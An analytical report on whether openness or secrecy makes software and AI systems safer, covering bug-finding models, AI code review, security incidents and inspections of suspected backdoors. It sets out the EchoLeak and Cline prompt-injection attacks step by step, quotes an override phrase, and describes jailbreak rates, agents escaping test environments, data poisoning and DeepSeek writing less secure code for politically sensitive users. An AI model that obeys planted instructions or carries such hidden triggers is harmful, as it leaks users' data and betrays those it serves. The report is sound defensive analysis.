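- **Better programmers.** People may write more carefully if they know that strangers will read their code, so open programs may start out with fewer bugs.

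Secrecy can also keep defenders away without anyone noticing. For about 20 years, banks protected cash-machine PINs with special processors that few outsiders examined, so the lack of published attacks didn't show that the processors were secure. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson reports that the technology became largely ineffective.

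A program's size can favour attackers whether its code is open or closed. Anderson assumed that programs contain about one bug for every 35 lines, which would put a million bugs in a program of 35 million lines. If each bug turns up once in a billion hours of testing, an attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one. Defenders who spend a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, or one in a thousand, so they have almost certainly missed the one the attacker found.

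Complexity also matters because most problems come from recently added code. If a company adds features as fast as it fixes old bugs, its program never gets more dependable. Anderson suspected that commercial vendors were more prone to this than volunteers.

### Comparisons of real programs

*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared eight open and nine closed packages that do similar jobs, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer, or Apache and Microsoft's web server. The data came from a US government database of published vulnerabilities, as of January 2009, and a search for patches. The table gives the median package in each group.

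| | Open (8) | Closed (9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median severity of vulnerabilities, from 0 to 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of vulnerabilities that were highly severe | 30.3% | 46.0% |
| Share of vulnerabilities still unpatched | 17.6% | 30.4% |

Open software does better in all three rows. But neither difference in severity was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.06), and Schryen concludes that the particular vendor's policy matters more than whether the code is open. A test of only 17 packages would miss all but large differences, so it can't support firm conclusions.

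The patching figures support the point about vendors. The unpatched share ranged from 5% to 26% among the open packages and from 4% to 66% among the closed ones. Microsoft made six of the nine closed packages, including those with the lowest and highest shares, Office 2003 (4%) and Internet Explorer 7 (66%). Much of the apparent difference between open and closed software may therefore be a difference between Microsoft's products.

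Counting vulnerabilities is even less informative. Firefox 2 had 167 published vulnerabilities and Internet Explorer 7 had 74, but OpenOffice had 19 and Microsoft Office had 99. More people look for flaws in popular programs, and large programs have more flaws to find. Schryen could not adjust for size because reliable line counts existed for only a few packages. A closed vendor may also fix a flaw without telling anyone, so that the flaw never enters the database.

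In 12 of the 17 packages, people kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate. Anderson's model predicts a slow decline, so either the packages had so many vulnerabilities that years of fixes made little difference, or more people were looking each year. Eric Rescorla had earlier argued from similar data that two people rarely find the same bug. If so, publishing a bug along with its patch helps attackers more than it hinders them, because some users never install the patch. Andy Ozment found signs in the operating system OpenBSD that people do rediscover bugs, and he argued for publishing bugs.

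Publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone reads it carefully. Schryen cites a finding that half of the vulnerabilities in OpenBSD's original code survived for at least 2.6 years, even though its developers are known for their attention to security. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open code, reported that vulnerabilities went undetected for four years on average, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (2020).

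Newer figures look worse, though they are hard to interpret. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) analysed 31,267 vulnerability reports on 14,675 open-source packages. Reports grew by 98% a year while packages grew by 25%, and the average lifespan of a vulnerability rose by 85%. Open software may be getting less secure, or more people may be searching for bugs and finding older ones, which would be good news.

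None of these studies compares the same program with and without published code. Anderson suggested looking for programs that had split into an open and a closed version, which would come closer to a fair test.

### AI as a reader of code

AI agents will read as much open source code as someone is willing to pay for, which weakens the old complaint that hardly anyone reads it.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known *logic bugs* in four open-source projects. A logic bug makes a program break a rule it should follow, often without crashing. Given only the unpatched source code, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs by reviewing the code as an agent. *Fuzzing*, which feeds a program many varied inputs, found none, even with the model's help.

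Newer models did much better. With the same review method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory probably explains some of the improvement, because the later models recognised many of the older bugs without seeing any code. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. The tests also turned up 316 other bugs in old versions of the projects. The maintainers had not yet fixed 127 of these and did not know about them.

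When the researchers also told Mythos 5 which rule each program was supposed to follow, code review found 20 of the 21 bugs, and informal proofs of correctness found all 21. This may give defenders an advantage, since the people who wrote a program are more likely than attackers to know what it should do.

Closed programs usually reach customers as *compiled* code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. In Anderson's model, the value of keeping source code secret depends on how much harder bugs are to find without it. He cites an estimate that they are three to five times harder to find in mature systems. If AI models learn to work with compiled code almost as well as with source code, that factor will approach one and keeping the source secret will protect very little.

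There is some evidence that they can. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This shows that a model can reason precisely about machine instructions that few people would want to read. It did not test whether a model can find flaws in closed programs, because the libraries' source code was public.

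### Proofs instead of tests

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes how Claude proved that 239 entry points into software libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into exact mathematical statements and then wrote the proofs. A separate program called Rocq checked every step, so nobody had to read all 180 million lines.

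Unlike a test, a proof covers all the inputs within its conditions, including those nobody thought to try. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that one bug Claude found along the way, in an image decoder, needed about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory to appear. Random testing would be very unlikely to find it. In some cases Claude repaired the code and then proved that the repaired version was sound.

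The guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions named in each proof, and only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simulated Linux environment. A valid proof can also prove the wrong thing. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post on AI discoveries in cryptography, points out that machine-checked proofs depend heavily on how the theorem is phrased, and that judging the phrasing often takes a human expert.

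A serious obstacle to proving similar things about language models is that nobody knows how to write "this chatbot never helps a thief" as an exact statement about billions of weights. The equivalent claim about a program can be exact, as in "this library never writes outside its own memory."

### The race to use the same tools

If AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, Anderson's model implies that the effects cancel eventually, but not at first. Suppose defenders have tested a program for 10,000 hours and attackers then spend 1,000 hours on it. By the formula above, the attackers will find about $0.095k$ bugs that the defenders missed.

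Suppose a new tool makes everyone 100 times faster at finding bugs. The attackers' next 1,000 hours then equal 100,000 of the old ones, and they find about $2.4k$ bugs, 25 times as many as without the tool. If the defenders spend 1,000 hours with the tool before the attackers start using it, the attackers find about $0.65k$. The defenders would need about 10,000 hours with it to bring the number back to the original figure.

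These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters who uses the tools first. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that an open letter on cyber defence in August 2026 described a "defenders' window" in which AI could help fix weaknesses that had accumulated for years. The letter also predicted that attacks using AI would become more common and more complicated.

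It is less safe than it was in 2002 to assume that bugs will be fixed promptly, because finding them is no longer the slowest step. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that the people who assess and fix bugs are struggling to keep up with what models find. Schryen points out that repairs can also create new vulnerabilities.

### How much long public scrutiny guarantees

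Cryptography has followed Kerckhoffs more faithfully than any other field. The US standards institute, NIST, chooses new algorithms through public competitions, in which experts try to break one another's published designs.

HAWK, a candidate digital signature scheme, had survived two years of public scrutiny. Then Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in the field, found a much better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the expected work from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had put HAWK into use.

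AES, which NIST adopted in 2001, is one of the most studied ciphers in the world, and it held up better. The same model made the best attack on a weakened version 200 to 800 times faster, but that version has only seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and even the faster attack is completely impractical. Two researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the attack was correct.

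In December 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were reported to have separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026, joint statement). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's newer standards, which should withstand quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

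The statement doesn't name the algorithms, so we can't tell from it how closely experts had studied them. It is still strong evidence that a system can be widely used for some time while containing a mathematical flaw that nobody has reported. Public scrutiny makes flaws less likely but doesn't rule them out, and its effectiveness depends on who is looking and with what tools.

This does not strengthen the case for secret algorithms. A secret algorithm could contain the same flaw, and fewer people would have been looking for it. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and moving their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, so they are using secrecy to gain time for a repair. They also cite Shafi Goldwasser, who co-wrote the 2022 proofs about undetectable backdoors, for the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

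### Applying the lessons to AI

Hall and colleagues think AI developers could learn three things from this history. Developers should describe the failures their systems do not protect against, as well as those they do. They should welcome outsiders who look for flaws, and agree on how to report those flaws. And since most people can neither understand AI nor avoid it, there should be institutions that check it on the public's behalf.

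Some see outside scrutiny of AI today as much like outside scrutiny of software decades ago. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some researchers have been told to remove parts of their findings. Software security researchers once faced similar hostility, but many software companies now pay for bug reports, and researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it.

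Hall and colleagues also identify places where the analogy weakens. In conventional software, the program is mostly separate from the private data it handles. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so outsiders may need that data to understand the model, but publishing it could expose private information. It is also less clear whom to warn about a flaw. If a model can reveal text it has memorised, the people concerned include its developer, the owners of the text and anyone the text describes.

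Developers also train models to score well on particular measures. Publishing these measures helps outsiders understand a model, but it also helps people game them. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security, where publishing how a system works does not normally make the system less useful. They cite Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison than computer security, because vulnerabilities in AI and biology are both hard to fix.

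### Source code and weights

The most important difference between open-source software and open-weight models is that people can read a program's published source code, but publishing a model's weights does not make the model readable. Weights are more like compiled code, but harder to read, because every machine instruction has a fixed meaning and a single weight does not.

Anderson's argument assumes that openness speeds up attackers and defenders by about the same factor. There is little reason to expect this of open weights. Attackers can use the weights without understanding them, for instance by retraining the model. Defenders can run the same searches for weaknesses as attackers, but they would have to understand the weights to rule a weakness out, and some planted backdoors would escape them however long they looked.

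Developers choose the training data and the training program, so these are closer to source code than the weights are. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the successful teams made their breakthrough by examining the training data. Developers who publish the weights but not the data therefore withhold what might help inspectors most.

Repairs also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. When a maintainer fixes a line of Linux, other programmers can read the change and see whether it removes the bug. Retraining a model to remove a weakness may change millions of weights at once, so outsiders who compare the old and new versions mostly have to test whether the weakness is gone.

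## What security incidents in deployed AI systems were traced to

If opacity makes AI systems easier to attack, some real breaches should trace back to a weakness that secrecy or unreadability hid from the defenders. One way to check is to ask whether publishing more about the system or making the model readable to engineers would have helped prevent a breach, or whether ordinary precautions, such as cancelling a stolen password, would have been enough.

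Several of these answers can be yes at once, because most attacks succeed only when several things go wrong. Ordinary precautions would have prevented nearly all of the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026. Prompt injection is a partial exception, because it exploits how the model itself behaves.

### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their company's emails and documents. It looks up relevant material and adds it to the model's prompt. In January 2025 the security researchers at Aim Labs found that a stranger could exploit this by sending an employee a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out how the attack works:

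1. The attacker words the email as a normal request to the employee, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model follows the email's instructions.
3. The model puts an image in its answer, and the image's web address contains the confidential text. Microsoft's software removes outside links from answers, but it misses links in this particular format.
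4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. Microsoft blocks unknown websites, but it allows a Teams service that will fetch the address on the browser's behalf, which delivers the text to the attacker.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything. The email also contains an instruction for the model not to mention it, so the employee might notice only a broken image.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak vulnerability 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It deployed a fix in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published the details, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack on customers.

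Aim Labs found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot without needing the model's weights or the design of Microsoft's filters. Microsoft already knew about the general problem, despite the model's opacity. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), someone had reported a similar flaw in Copilot in February 2024, in which a phishing email got the model to put private data into a link. The programmer Simon Willison had seen such attacks in a dozen products, and in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* he blames them on a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these stops the attack.

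### Why prompt injection has no clean fix

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older kind of attack.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A website might look up customers by pasting whatever name they type into the command "find the record for this name". An attacker can type a name followed by another command, such as one to delete every record, and the database may carry it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database treats anything the customer types as a name, even if it looks like a command.

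A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and calculates

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{instructions, question, email})$$

Nothing in this calculation marks the email as text to read but not obey. Developers can put labels around the email and train the model to respect them, which helps, but the labels are just more tokens. Blocking phrases like "ignore previous instructions" doesn't solve the problem because attackers can reword them in endless ways.

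David C could explain this weakness without looking at any model's weights, but opacity matters when developers try to fix it. Training can make a model much less likely to follow instructions in an email, but nobody can verify from the model's internals that it will ignore every emailed instruction it should. Passing every test doesn't prove this either.

Being able to read a model might not be enough to secure it. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. If that holds for real products, some prompt injections would still work on a model that engineers could read, and they would still have to limit what the model can do.

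David C recommends such limits. One simple rule is to reduce a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, Copilot could not open confidential files while it was processing an outsider's email. But an employee who wanted to compare a supplier's emailed offer with the company's internal budget would have to do it without Copilot's help.

SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults, and David C fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect several layers of defence to eventually control most prompt injection, but not eliminate it.

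### A bug report that ran commands

Cline is an AI coding assistant whose source code is public. In December 2025, its developers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports posted on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the agent could run commands. In the company's own *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands.

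The agent could not publish software itself, but it shared temporary storage with an automated process that could. An attacker could put instructions in a report's title, get the agent to plant files in that storage, and steal the publishing credentials when the other process loaded the files.

The security researcher Adnan Khan warned Cline about this on 1 January 2026, but nobody acted on the warning until he published it on 9 February. Cline's developers then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials, but they deleted the wrong *token* (a string that works like a password) and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline, which also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers. Fortunately for the users, OpenClaw is not malicious. The altered version was available for about eight hours,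 and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

Public disclosure may have helped the attacker. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) asks whether someone read Khan's article and used the attack before Cline had finished its repairs. But Cline had left a private warning unanswered for more than five weeks, so keeping the vulnerability secret would probably have left it in place for longer.

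### Malware packaged with models

People who download a model often download code along with its weights. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. The script faked loading a model, and then a function named like a safety check downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

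The imitation reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the uploader almost certainly inflated this number. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that looked automatically generated.

In an earlier case, ReversingLabs found malicious code in two models on Hugging Face. The models were stored in Pickle, a file format that can run code as soon as someone loads the model. Hugging Face's scanner had missed the code, probably because the uploader had compressed the files in an unusual way. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report in January 2025 and improved the scanner.

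Neither attack involved the weights. The imitation's script was public and in ordinary code that any programmer could have read before running it. The imitation is the clearest case of a system that deceived people even though the relevant part was open and readable.

### Stolen tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, owned by the software company Salesloft. Customers connect it to other services, such as Salesforce, where they keep sales records. In August 2025 attackers used tokens for these connections to take data from hundreds of organisations in ten days. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform and searched the stolen data for more passwords and keys.

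CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* gives Salesloft's explanation. The attackers had access to the company's GitHub account as early as March and copied code from it over several months. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens, without needing to trick the chatbot's model.

Salesloft's statements about the breach may have added to the harm. The company first said that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were exposed. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's security team, two days after its first warning about the thefts, advised all Drift customers to treat every connected token as potentially compromised. Customers who relied on Salesloft's first account could have left stolen tokens active in the meantime. That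 harm would have come from poor information about the incident rather than secrecy about how a model works.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes how, in July 2025, an attacker used a stolen token with excessive permissions to add an instruction to Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The instruction was to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon's systems automatically included it in an official release, but it never ran because the attacker had made a syntax error.

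Here is how the five main cases compare:

| Case | Would publishing more have prevented it? | Would a readable model have prevented it? | Which ordinary controls would have sufficed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | Probably not | Perhaps, if engineers could then verify a fix | Keeping outside emails away from confidential files, or blocking outside images |
| Cline | No, the code was already public | Perhaps, for the same reason | Denying the agent commands, or deleting the right token |
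| Imitation Privacy Filter | No, the script was already public | No | Checking who published the model, or reading the script |
| Drift | No | No | Detecting the intruders in GitHub, or protecting the tokens |
| Amazon Q | No | No | Limiting the token's permissions, or reviewing the change |

The last column is easy to fill in after an incident. Microsoft had three controls that should have stopped EchoLeak (the prompt injection filter, the link remover and the list of permitted websites), but the attack got past all of them. Still, a company can add or repair a control without waiting for progress in interpretability.

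### The missing backdoor

None of these cases involved a backdoor in a model's weights. Matsuoka reviewed evidence published up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensically confirmed backdoor in the weights of any released model. This is a negative finding from one review, but other candidate cases don't meet that standard either.

Security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely ranked them as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, the chatbots probably found the page by searching the web, because 24 hours is almost certainly too little time for it to have entered the training data and changed a model's weights.

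An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert trade in planting false data and backdoors in large models, but names no affected model. 0DIN, which pays for reports of flaws in AI, interprets another case as poisoning of a model in public use.

Matsuoka's wider collection of evidence shows a similar pattern. His summary of the strongest evidence has 18 entries: nine controlled experiments, two flaws found in real products, and seven confirmed incidents. Backdoors in weights appear only among the experiments. The confirmed incidents include an August 2025 attack in which ordinary malware used coding agents already on victims' computers to search for sensitive files. Companies also disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments, which Matsuoka attributes largely to poor isolation. The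 entries illustrate different kinds of attack, so their proportions don't show how common each kind is.

### Red teams and databases

A *red team* attacks its own organisation's products to find flaws before outsiders do. By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products in over 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple techniques often worked as well as attacks computed from a model's weights, and sometimes worked better. One image-reading model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the team wrote the same requests on a picture.

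Other flaws had nothing to do with the model. One video service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, which could have let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a malicious file. Outside researchers had also found that someone watching encrypted traffic from GPT-4 or Copilot could often reconstruct the answers from the lengths of the tokens. Understanding the model's internals would not prevent this leak, which better encryption practice would fix.

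The red team's report consists of lessons and case studies, so it doesn't show what share of flaws had each cause. Public databases don't provide this figure reliably either. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, for example, describes the Cline attack using five published reports, two of them from Cline itself. Its list of similar incidents covers copyright, stereotypes in generated images, and climate misinformation on YouTube, so counting causes across such a mixed collection would be of little use for judging security.

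GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* list the stolen token and a flaw in a related program that did not check where connections came from. Any website a developer visited could exploit this flaw to send prompts to a running agent and make it execute code. The attack was more harmful because the agent followed the prompts, but the flaw was an ordinary programming mistake.

### What incident records miss

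Incident databases omit backdoors that nobody detects, which could greatly distort the record. INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, lists several reasons why data poisoning is hard to detect, including poisoned data that look normal and models that keep behaving normally. If stolen tokens and backdoors each caused 50 breaches in a year, and investigators identified 90% of the breaches from stolen tokens but only 2% of those from backdoors, the record would show 45 breaches from stolen tokens and one from a backdoor. Backdoors would appear to cause about 2% of breaches instead of half.

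There is no evidence that the true numbers are anything like this. A backdoor that emptied bank accounts would leave victims and transaction records, giving investigators a reason to look for it, but one that slightly changed a model's advice could go unnoticed for years.

Companies also choose what to disclose. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers and customers did not have to do anything, so they might never have heard of it if outsiders had not found it. The security firms HiddenLayer and ReversingLabs sell products that protect AI systems, so they are most likely to report the kinds of attack their tools can find.

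Even companies that investigate thoroughly seldom look for a cause inside the model. Cline's developers checked two months of releases against the source code and compared the altered package with the previous one file by file. Rizwan explains how instructions could reach Claude and what they could make it do, but not why Claude would follow them. Investigators may have little choice, since Bullwinkel and colleagues say they have little insight into why a prompt succeeds in getting harmful content out of a model. If poisoned training data had made Claude unusually likely to follow a phrase in the bug report's title, Cline's developers would probably still have blamed the agent's permissions and the token.

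## Inspections of systems suspected of hidden weaknesses

Governments and companies sometimes inspect systems that have done no known harm, because they suspect that someone has hidden something inside. In the best-documented recent cases, the system came from a rival country or a competing company, so whoever raised the suspicion usually had something to gain from it.

### Huawei's equipment in Britain

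The most thorough of these inspections concerned telecoms equipment rather than AI. Huawei, a Chinese company, supplies equipment for Britain's phone and internet networks, and people worried that this might give the Chinese state access to them. In November 2010 Huawei opened an inspection centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owns the centre, but the centre's staff need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and outside auditors check each year that it can work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The centre is allowed to hold all of Huawei's source code. In 2018 it completed 39 product evaluations.

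The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) records that inspectors told British network operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems that year. Many were basic, such as default passwords and weak cryptography, and some that the inspectors had reported before were still there in newer versions.

The inspectors compared two versions of the software for a mobile base station. The older one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. The newer one had only six full copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

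Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safe versions of certain memory-handling functions. In the code for one circuit board that communicates with untrusted equipment, roughly one in eight direct calls to these functions still went to an unsafe version. In some of the source code, programmers had defined a function with "safe" in its name that simply ran the unsafe one. The oversight board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

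The inspectors found signs of concealment, but the programmers seemed to be hiding sloppy work. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which oversees the inspections for the government, did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference.

Readers drew opposite conclusions from the report. Huawei (2019) announced that it confirmed its equipment had no backdoors, a much broader claim than the NCSC had made about the defects it knew of. The law firm Skadden wrote in its briefing *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) that the report bolstered American officials' concerns.

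Whether the flaws were deliberate may matter less than it seems. A spy can use an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one, and anyone who plants a flaw has reason to make it look like a beginner's mistake. With hundreds of flaws in the code, inspectors would find it very hard to show that none was deliberate.

### Why access to source code wasn't enough

The board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term, partly because the inspectors did not know whether they had been reading the right code.

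The equipment runs a compiled version of the source code, called a *binary*. Inspectors who have read the source therefore need to know that the installed binary came from that source and nothing else. They can check this by compiling the source themselves and comparing the two binaries, provided that the same source reliably compiles to the same binary.

Huawei's process could not reliably build identical software from the same source code. The machines that compiled the software contained leftovers from earlier jobs, some of the tools could produce different results from the same source, and the inspectors could not easily recreate many of the build set-ups. The inspectors had managed a repeatable build for one product, but no British operator could install that version. Work on three more products was behind schedule. The inspectors and the NCSC concluded that it would be better to redesign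 the whole process from scratch.

Even a perfect match would have shown only that the inspectors had the right code, not that the code was secure. The board could not assume that findings about one product applied to others, because Huawei's teams worked differently. The board also had not seen a credible plan for repairs. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years but had not yet said how it would use the money. The board's next report again gave only limited assurance, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

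The inspections probably made British networks safer, because operators could plan around defects they knew about. The NCSC said it could offer even limited assurance only because the inspectors understood the defects fairly well.

Open-weight AI models avoid part of Huawei's problem, since users can run the exact file that inspectors examined. But inspectors would have to repeat the training to check that the weights came from the stated training data. Few outsiders could afford this for a large model, and developers rarely publish all the data.

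### China's suspicion of Nvidia's H20 chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American company Nvidia over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia had designed the H20, a chip for running AI, to comply with US limits on exports to China. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that the regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

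The regulator gave two main grounds for summoning Nvidia, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking, and unnamed American experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025) links the lawmakers' call to a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025.

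These were good reasons to ask questions, but not evidence about the H20. A technology can be mature without being built into a particular chip, and lawmakers would have had less reason to demand tracking if the chips already had it. The regulator's statement included no test results.

The accusation lacked technical evidence, and outsiders could not easily check Nvidia's denial. The chips were opaque to outsiders mostly because Nvidia kept the designs secret, since its own engineers can read them. Chinese engineers could buy H20s and watch for unexpected signals, but a dormant shutdown function might send none until someone used it.

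The regulator may have had other motives. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, notes that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after the US government approved H20 exports. In December, Colville (2025), in *Qwen in Uganda; A Self-Driving Car Accident; China’s SE Asia Expansion*, cited a Financial Times report that Chinese regulators wanted to limit sales of Nvidia chips in China. Chinese commentators were also stressing the need for self-sufficiency in chips. Limits on sales would therefore not be good evidence that anyone had found a backdoor.

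### American tests of DeepSeek

American officials have similar fears about Chinese AI models, including that hidden backdoors could send users' information to someone else. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that nobody has established this with solid evidence.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones, and NIST published the results in September 2025 as *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When the testers used a common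 jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These vulnerabilities are serious, but they don't look like a backdoor for the Chinese state, because any attacker could exploit them. A planted backdoor would ideally work only for those who knew the trigger.

A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek had put less work into training its models to resist attack. Researchers at Cisco found that some Western open-weight models were also easy to jailbreak. ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’* reports success rates for attacks spread over several messages, which ranged from about 26% for a small Google model to 93% for one from the French company Mistral. Cisco attributed the differences to how much each developer had focused on safety training and on raw ability. (Its attacks were different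 from CAISI's, so the percentages are not comparable.)

CAISI is not neutral. Its mission statement includes representing US interests abroad and ensuring US dominance of international standards. Howard Lutnick, who heads its parent department, presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of American and "adversary AI". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that an independent index did not show the widening gap in ability that CAISI later reported between Chinese and American models.

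None of this makes the security figures wrong. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the published weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service. Others can download the same weights and try their own attacks, but they cannot repeat CAISI's private tests exactly.

### Worse code for some users

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported behavior in DeepSeek-R1 that looked more like a hidden trigger. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes how the company's researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only who the code was supposedly for. They tried 121 variations and ran each task five times per variation.

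When the prompt included no added description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

Each variation produced 250 answers. If the baseline also had 250, and the answers are independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 variations compared with the baseline, three or four such gaps would probably appear even if the descriptions made no difference, so the Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. The overall pattern is more convincing, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government, led to significantly less secure code.

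A second AI judged whether the code was secure, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy in a sample that a person had also scored. Random mistakes by this judge would usually make a real difference look smaller and would not create a false one, but the judge could create one if it reacted to politically sensitive words in the code.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which unintentionally affected its code. CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits from concern about such flaws, but it chose the less alarming explanation.

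Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) describes a related test that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran in May 2026. Three of the four Chinese models wrote code with more vulnerabilities when the user seemed to work for the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder showed the largest increase, about 130%. Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model tested, wrote more secure code for apparent government users than for neutral ones.

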